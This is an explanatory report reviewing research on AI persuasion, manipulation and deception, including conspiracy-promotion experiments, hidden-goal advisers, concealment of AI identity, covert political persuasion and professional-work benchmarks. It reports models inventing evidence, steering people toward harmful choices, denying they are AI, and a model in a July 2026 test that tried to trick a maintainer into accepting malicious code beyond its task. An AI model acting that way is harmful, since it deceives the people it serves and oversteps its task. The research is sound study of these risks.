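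These experiments tested whether a model persuades more when it tailors its words to the listener. A campaign can also use personal data to decide whom to contact, and that may matter more. In the Levers study, the average shift was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 among everyone, though those who disagreed also had more room to move. The experiments also used limited personal details, such as age, party and a paragraph about the person's opinions. An assistant that someone has confided in every day for a year would know far more about them.

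## Whether models can manipulate as well as inform

Even if models persuade people mainly by giving them information, they could still mislead people with false information. True claims usually have more good evidence behind them than false ones, but few people check a claim in the middle of a conversation. An invented figure may therefore persuade them as well as a real one, and a model can write either in under a second.

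### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues tested whether models can manipulate as well as inform. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

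The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Participants started with an average confidence of 55 in the theory. The model lowered their confidence by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favor. The difference between the sizes of these two effects was small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and raised belief by 11.9 points.

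These averages don't show that large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Promoting a theory led many people to take it a little more seriously, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

People didn't seem to notice when the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the model as less adversarial, and its arguments as stronger and more informative, when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. They had chosen theories they half believed, so they may have given higher ratings partly because they liked hearing someone agree. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the debunking model received higher ratings, so the preference may not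 be general.

After the model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The damage was reversible, at least when the correction came immediately and covered every false claim. Outside an experiment, people may never hear a correction, or may hear it months later or from a source they distrust.

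In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theories had much less effect on what people would post. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised private belief by more than 20 points, but the share who would post in favor rose by less than 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, a model could convince many people of a false theory without getting them to spread it.

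### What an accuracy rule changes

In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and it raised belief by only 4.6 points. The instruction did little or nothing to weaken its debunking, which still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try to, which accounts for part of the change. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did follow its instructions, its effect was still only 64% of what it was without the rule.

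The effect that remained illustrates how true statements can mislead, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". For example, a real estate agent might tell a buyer that the basement stayed dry all summer without mentioning that it floods every winter. Checking each of the agent's statements separately would reveal no errors. Even without the accuracy rule, most of the claims GPT-4o made in favor of conspiracy theories were accurate, and its most accurate conversations raised belief in them by about 11 points.

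The fourth experiment compared four leading models of early 2026. The researchers gave all of them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory as instructed | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
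| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. People came away believing the theories less, so the model could change minds, and its behavior reflects a safeguard rather than a lack of skill. Among the other three models, those that made false claims more often were not more persuasive. Claude had the largest estimated effect and the smallest share of false claims, but the margins of error overlap and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

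These results apply to people who were already undecided, so they don't show whether a model could persuade a firm skeptic to believe a conspiracy theory. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

### Advice from a model with a hidden goal

Someone who asks an assistant which fitness tracker to buy may be easier to mislead than someone in a debate, because they assume the assistant is on their side. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product, for example, might be over budget, carry hidden subscription costs or not exist. Participants rated the options before and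 after discussing them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

One version of the model tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulative strategies from psychology. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second version and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the first. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative version. The paper gives the rate for the helpful version as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results, both well below 60%.

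The list of strategies added almost nothing to these rates. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that using manipulative tactics more often didn't reliably lead to more change. The strategies may even have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who dealt with the third version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the second. Most people still called both versions helpful.

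Sabour and colleagues show that a model can exploit an adviser's position, but they had no human advisers for comparison, so they don't show that it does so better than a person would. A salesperson on commission might have done as well. The products had no brand names and nobody spent their own money, so participants had less reason to be careful. Each group had only about 39 people, so smaller differences, such as any benefit from the strategies, would be hard to detect.

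### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

A model can also gain influence by making people want to keep talking to it. AISI's review of its own research, dated December 7, 2026, covers dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, but most of these studies measured interactions too brief to count as a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

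The researchers varied how much the chatbot acted as if it were forming a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Adding more of the vector made the model joke, confide and express feelings more, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Participants talked with one of five versions, about either personal matters or UK politics.

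At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions also made people 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. People who had talked with them were also more interested in having an AI companion in the future. About 23% of all participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call signals of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk with a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one.

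At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. On average, people said goodbye to the cold versions about as often as to the friendly ones, which makes the figure less striking. A moderately friendly version produced the most goodbyes and the strongest attachment, while the friendliest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the moderate level of friendliness.

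*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes these patterns as "addiction-like". Kirk and colleagues are more cautious because a month with the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or loneliness. They think the downside may be that people could have spent the time on other things.

The study also does not establish whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. The friendlier versions raised people's reliance on the chatbot, which included acting on its advice, by only 2.7 points. Barnes imagines a companion with far more influence, comparable to a charismatic partner's. But four weeks of short conversations with a 2024 model are a weak test of how much influence a companion might gain over several years.

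### Hiding that it is an AI

A model can deceive people about what it is without saying anything false about the world. *RealityTest* (2026), another AISI study, measured how often models admit to being an AI when asked. It collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who imagined trying to find out whether they were talking with a person. Only 31% of the questions were direct. In others, people asked whether the speaker was married or suggested a video call.

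The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent, without instructing them whether to admit to being an AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted it 92% of the time, GPT-4o 13%, and the lowest model 8%. Six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model, so a person who gets an evasive answer might get an honest one by asking differently.

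It was also easy to get models to conceal that they were AI. When the researchers added a single sentence telling the three best models of each type to hide it, the models disclosed it only 3% to 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed it in less than 5% of cases, compared with close to 90% when it had no role to play.

This measures what models tend to do under different instructions. It doesn't show how convincing they are, because no person judged the replies. An evasive answer that counts as concealment, for example, might make a suspicious customer more suspicious.

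### Whether models are better liars than people

Evidence on how well models deceive is thinner, and much of it comes from games. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to identify them by talking. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) had language models play the game, then gave an automated detector transcripts of their games and of games between people. The detector identified the mafia less often in the models' games, which the researchers attribute to the models being better at deception. Another possible explanation is that innocent models sound much like guilty ones, which would make the mafia hard to detect even if no model lied well.

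People have also tried to catch a lying model themselves. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a detective game that the public played in Italy over three days. In 415 completed sessions, players identified the deceptive AI 56.6% of the time. Its answers tended to be shorter, more hedged and less helpful, but players didn't use these clues. They had little chance to learn the pattern, since a session averaged fewer than five turns.

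*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* goes further, stating that AI beats humans at deception. Games are a sensible place to test this because everyone playing has agreed to be lied to. But a player in the game Mafia only has to seem innocent until the game ends, while someone impersonating a colleague has to get the details of a real office right to fool the people who work there.

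### Fraud and the number of people reached

Better deception would do the most obvious harm in fraud, but the amount of money lost can't show whether criminals have become more convincing. *RealityTest* cites an April 2025 news report that fraud involving deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) had already caused $200 million in losses that year. Losses can grow because each attempt works better, but also because criminals make more attempts or choose richer victims.

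Suppose a fraudster writes to 1,000 people by hand and deceives 2 of them. With a language model, the same fraudster writes to 50,000 people and deceives 50. The fraudster now has 25 times as many victims, even though the messages are less convincing and the success rate has halved from 0.2% to 0.1%. AISI's review lists influence operations that use AI to produce content quickly and in many languages, which also increases reach more than skill.

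Surveys are not a good way to measure AI fraud. *RealityTest* asked 503 people in the UK whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a person or an AI. Almost 63% had, mostly in customer service, and few mentioned fraud. *RealityTest* suggests this is because fraud is rarer. But the survey would also miss the most successful deceptions, because the victims never suspected anything.

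A direct test of skill at deception would send human and AI messages to similar people and compare the share deceived by each. Sabour and colleagues included a nonexistent product as one of their harmful options, but they didn't compare the model with a human fraudster.

### What models do without instructions to persuade

In nearly all these experiments, the model had instructions to influence people. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked at ordinary conversations instead. They took 40 questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work, and simulated 6,000 conversations in which five models answered a user, with or without instructions to persuade. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled the persuasive techniques in each reply, including its own.

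When models were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies still contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same questions. Much of this is honest persuasion or simply a useful answer, because the definition of a technique is broad. The most common technique was a logical argument, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. If a student with depression asks for help, mentioning that millions of other people have it too also counts as a technique.

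Framing, or presenting information in a way that favors one interpretation, appeared in 34.3% of the models' replies. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, which Poungpeth and colleagues worry could validate harmful beliefs. People used negative emotions and personal stories more than the models did, and only people made threats. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the models used framing more often and mostly stopped inviting users to think the question over for themselves.

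The audit shows that models routinely write in a style that could persuade. Its users were simulated, so it doesn't show whether that style changes anyone's mind. The labels are also imperfect, and even human annotators agreed only moderately on the rarer techniques.

A model may also deceive someone to achieve another goal. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a model tried to trick the real maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. AISI says this was outside the scope of the model's task. Straight Arrow's *What is ‘Social Engineering?’* reports that 17 of the 19 instances of deception in the incident came from Anthropic's Mythos model.

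### Safeguards when the operator wants to deceive

The accuracy rule and GPT-5.2's refusals are good evidence that developers can make a model much less useful for spreading falsehoods. GPT-5.2 refused even though researchers had explicitly allowed it to lie, so some protection can still work when a dishonest operator controls only the instructions. The rule given to GPT-4o would not protect against such an operator, who could delete it because it was itself an instruction.

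An operator who found GPT-5.2 uncooperative in early 2026 could also have switched to one of the three other models, which promoted conspiracy theories in at least 88% of conversations. With enough technical skill, an operator can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, as in the first conspiracy experiment. One developer's good safeguards therefore protect its users, but they reduce deception overall only if the alternatives are worse, more expensive or equally well protected.

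The EU's AI Act and a California law face a similar difficulty in requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI. A bank has good reason to make sure its chatbot complies, and regulators can use *RealityTest* to check. But a fraudster is already breaking the law and can tell the model to deny being an AI.

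## Whether persuasion carries over to ordinary life

A persuasive conversation affects ordinary life only if someone has it, changes their view, and then acts on the new view. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to talk with a model and then ask what they think, so they test only the second step. A few researchers have now tested the first step by letting people use an assistant for whatever they liked, or the third by giving them something real to sign.

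### From agreeing to signing

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI had instructions to get them to sign a real petition on a cause such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the treatment of pigs on farms. People counted as having signed only if they opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed a button. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

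In September 2025, the persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In March 2026, with different instructions and a set of four models, two of them newer, it raised the share by 19.7 points. In the first experiment, people could also do a tedious task, clicking up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for the petition's sponsor. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and even that result depended on one petition, about child poverty. Perhaps the AI's influence weakens when helping takes more effort.

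The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the AI choose among all the techniques. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was only 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment.

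The researchers conclude that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behavior. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because with only eight strategies the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Stronger evidence is that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Someone who already dislikes factory farming doesn't need more facts about pigs, but may need a push to sign the petition now.

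Information density, which explains much of the change in people's opinions, may therefore matter less to a campaign that wants its own supporters to act. People could also open the petition with one click when the conversation ended. A campaign that wants someone to vote three weeks later needs the effect to last, or needs to persuade them again at the right time.

### Before real elections

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that favored one candidate, and then rated their preference again. According to the press release in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants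 knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

The AI supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him, and the AI supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives these figures in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, which puts the effects at roughly four times those of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the US. When the AI argued without facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

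Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest change in opinion, more than 10 points, was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had held an opinion about Trump for years by 2024, while few had thought much about psychedelics law, which may explain why the AI had more influence on opinions about the ballot measure. The article also reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade.

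An effect four times that of a political advertisement is still small, since Vargiu and Nai estimate that such advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Ratings can also shift without changing votes. A Trump supporter who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale where 100 means firm support for Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump. About a third of the effect remained after a month, which would leave about 1 point of a 3-point shift. Advertisements can also reach people who would never message a campaign's chatbot.

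### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

A company with a popular assistant could quietly instruct it to favor a policy, reaching millions of people who came for help with recipes and spreadsheets, without having to recruit anyone. A clumsy version of this happened in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026.

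The researchers emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and enrolled 4,423 of them to use an assistant built for the study. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and could search the web, speak aloud and import people's preferences from their usual assistant. After at least four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 did too, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

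The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs, taxes and money. The assistant's hidden instruction was to mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit. For eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026, people in all three groups received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any topic.

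The assistant had few opportunities to bring up UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-instruction group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave everyone a daily economics story and suggested economic topics to discuss, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

| | Hidden instruction for eight weeks | One open conversation |
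|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The open conversation took place inside a survey like those in earlier experiments and had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues compare the effect of the hidden persuasion to that of campaign advertisements on how favorably people view a candidate.

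### Why the hidden campaign did so little

Part of the reason is that 40% of the group never saw UBI mentioned. If the instruction affected only those who did, its average effect on them was:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This estimate assumes that the other 40% didn't change, and that people who answered the final survey were as likely as the rest to have seen a mention. The researchers' estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD, because they count only people to whom the assistant argued its assigned side. Both estimates are less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD. If each exposed person had changed by 0.36 SD, the whole group would have moved by 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 SD. So reaching everyone would have made the campaign less than twice as effective, and the rest of the gap, a factor of about six, comes from something else.

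The most likely explanation is that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words in a hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. More remarks didn't clearly help either. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions didn't change detectably more. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, though these people chose what to talk about and may have differed in other ways.

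Another way to judge the hidden campaign is to ask how many users would need to have an open conversation to produce the same average change:

0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.09, or about 9% of users

The 9% estimate assumes that those users respond like the people in the survey and that nobody else's views change. It also compares an effect measured minutes after a conversation with one that built up, and perhaps faded, over eight weeks. If two-fifths of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as roughly happened with GPT-4o in an earlier experiment, the share would rise to about 24%. The hidden effect is also uncertain, and a value at the top of its interval would raise the 9% to 19%. Persuading 9% of users to sit through an argument about UBI would be hard, but the comparison suggests that an operator with a small, willing audience could have as much effect as one that secretly controls everybody's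 assistant.

A hidden slant can have more effect when people ask about the subject themselves. During the settling-in period, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. They had it tell some people that social media is good for mental health and give others a balanced account. The slanted version shifted opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero. People rarely ask an assistant about UBI, but they often ask which laptop to buy or whether a supplement works, so a company that wanted to influence those choices would have far more opportunities.

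Users noticed the hidden persuasion a little. They were more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to say the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and less inclined to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). Velez and colleagues argue that companies that secretly persuade users could therefore lose customers. Their data only partly support this, because users in the hidden-persuasion group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages.

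Several features of the experiment should have made persuasion easier than usual, including the choice of issue, the payments for regular use and the added economics topics. Other features made it harder. Participants had agreed to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, and the researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained. They also didn't retrain the models to be more persuasive or steer their web searches toward biased sources, as a determined company could.

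### Arguing with strangers on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers secretly ran GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, where they had plenty of chances to persuade people because users post there to hear arguments against their opinions. Posters can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes or seriously challenges their opinion. Over about four months, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

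The Decoder reports a success rate of 17% for a generic version of the AI and 18% for one that tailored its replies to the user, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The tailored version did better than 99% of the human users. But 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is only 7.7%, so the published rates must be based on only some of the comments. The tailored version used guesses about each person's age, race, gender, politics and location, yet it did only slightly better than the generic one, which fits the small gains from personal targeting in other experiments.

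The human rate is a weak comparison because it comes from people who may have written their comments quickly, while the researchers checked every AI comment for problematic content. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* also criticizes the study for not controlling for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the forum's reward system.

The AI posed as a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among other invented identities, which makes the result even harder to interpret. Readers who think they are hearing from a survivor may be swayed by that person's experience, regardless of what they think of the argument. The overall success rates combine the effects of the arguments and the lies, so we can't infer from them how well an honest AI would have done.

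OpenAI's lower in-house score for GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile, was based on contractors' ratings. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this method, citing research that rarely found a correlation between how persuasive a message seemed and how much it changed people's minds. OpenAI's score could therefore be too low or too high.

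Critics objected that nobody on the forum had given informed consent, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes. The university defended its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Pursuit reports that the ethics board had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personal tailoring without seeking its approval.

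Researchers who respond to these objections by asking for consent change what the experiment measures, because people who know that an AI will try to persuade them may be on their guard. The UBI experiment offers a compromise, since participants agreed in advance to possible persuasion without knowing the topic or whether it would happen to them.

### What it costs to change a vote

A campaign has to pay to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found that chatbots based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Newer models have since outperformed advertisements. They also tested ways to recruit people to talk with a chatbot. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of people reached who change their minds.

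| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, found through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, found through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, with members of a paid research panel | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of one assumption. In surveys, the videos also persuaded about 5% of people in the long run, but viewers in ordinary life pay less attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive outside a survey. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The calculation uses 1% for the videos and 100% for the chatbot. With the median answer instead, the videos would persuade 0.7% of viewers, and the cost would fall to:

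$0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

At that price, video advertising would be much cheaper than any of the chatbots. The chatbot's effect probably needs some reduction too, because Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than those on the research panel. But 14% may be too harsh, since someone who answers a chatbot is paying attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions as limitations. The published range ($48 to $75 in the final version of the paper) is better evidence of what it costs to find people than of whether chatbots are cheaper than advertisements.

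When participants were recruited through Meta and not paid, each conversation cost $3.68, of which only about $0.05 went to running the model. Cheaper AI would therefore hardly lower the cost per vote. A more persuasive model would lower it much more, since doubling the share of people persuaded would halve the cost from $74 to $37.

Finding enough people to talk with the chatbot is another problem. When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes. The research panel has only 110,000 US members, and talking with all of them would produce about 5,500 extra votes.

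### Influence operations and the 2026 elections

The petition study suggests that campaigns might get more out of chatbots by using them to encourage people who already agree with them to vote, which wouldn't require changing anyone's opinion. The researchers suspect that the main obstacle to changing behavior with AI is getting people to engage at all, since the choice of technique made little difference once a conversation had begun. A real test would be to have a chatbot contact randomly chosen supporters of a candidate shortly before an election, then check public records to see whether they voted at a higher rate than supporters it didn't contact.

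General-purpose assistants seem to have had few chances to influence the US midterms of November 2026. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own platform, 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms. The share of people who discussed the election at some point must be higher than these shares of conversations. But people who raise politics with a chatbot probably follow it most closely, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

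Most evidence about covert influence operations comes from reports by AI companies and governments. These describe the accounts that operators created, the text they generated and sometimes how many people saw it, but they can't show what those people would have believed otherwise. View counts don't measure persuasion, since a network with a million views may have persuaded nobody and a forgery could persuade the few officials it was meant for. The five operations that OpenAI reported in 2024 had low engagement, but this is reasonable evidence only about operations that have been detected.

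Election results are too blunt to fill this gap. Suppose a chatbot campaign moved 1% of voters from one candidate to the other in an evenly divided electorate. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a simple randomized experiment would need this many voters in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,200

The 0.25 is the variance of a vote that is equally likely to go either way. The UBI experiment had 2,566 people in its main comparison, so its interval of −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points rules out a large effect on support for the policy but not one that could decide a close race. This is evidence that brief, hidden remarks about one issue don't transform public opinion in two months. These experiments don't provide comparable evidence about several years of such remarks, or about an assistant that slants its answers on every political topic. Such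 an assistant would have more chances to persuade, but outside auditors would also have more slanted answers to find.

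## Whether models can do professional work to a professional standard

Tests of paid work measure a model's skill more directly than persuasion experiments, which rely on changes in other people's answers, because a grader can compare a model's report with one that a professional wrote. The three main tests give very different results for the best models of 2026. On GDPval, which compares single deliverables such as reports and spreadsheets, they score well above 50%. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of whole freelance projects, the highest score is 15.8%. When the research organization Epoch AI gave models some of its own work, the best met about two-thirds of the requirements but fell short of the standard for employees.

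### Single deliverables

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants and concierges. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, and picked the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and work mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a written request, usually some files, and a deliverable made by the professional. One accounting task, for example, is to prepare a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

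Other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled human and model deliverables for 220 of the tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

In 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, which affected the ratings, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5's PDFs often contained black squares until the researchers told it to look at its files before submitting them, which raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

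When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's in a comparison, their most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that could have done real damage, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. They judged another 23% better than the professional's version.

Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 70.9% of the time, according to DevContentOps' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2* (2025). By September 2026, several models had scored about 85% on the public tasks in an evaluation by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI. Mercor also tested them on new, unpublished tasks of the same kind.

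| Model | Score on public tasks | Score on new tasks | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 moves from last place on the public tasks to first on the new ones. Even if the new tasks are harder, that should lower every model's score by a similar amount. The most likely explanation is that some models had become good at the public tasks in particular, which developers have been able to study since 2025. The scores on the new tasks are therefore a better guide to how a model would handle an assignment it hasn't seen, though they are only roughly comparable with OpenAI's own figures.

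OpenAI now gives GDPval less prominence. It left the test out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether an AI agent can complete an entire freelance project. Most of its 240 projects are past work that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

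The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its output with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. They don't use a checklist, because a design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

In October 2025, the agent with the highest automation rate on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* was Manus, whose work passed on 2.5% of projects. *RLI* sorts the failures from that period into overlapping groups. The work was poor in 45.6% of failed projects, and some of it looked as if a child had made it. It was incomplete in 35.7%, for example because a video stopped early. Files were unusable in 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and looking up data.

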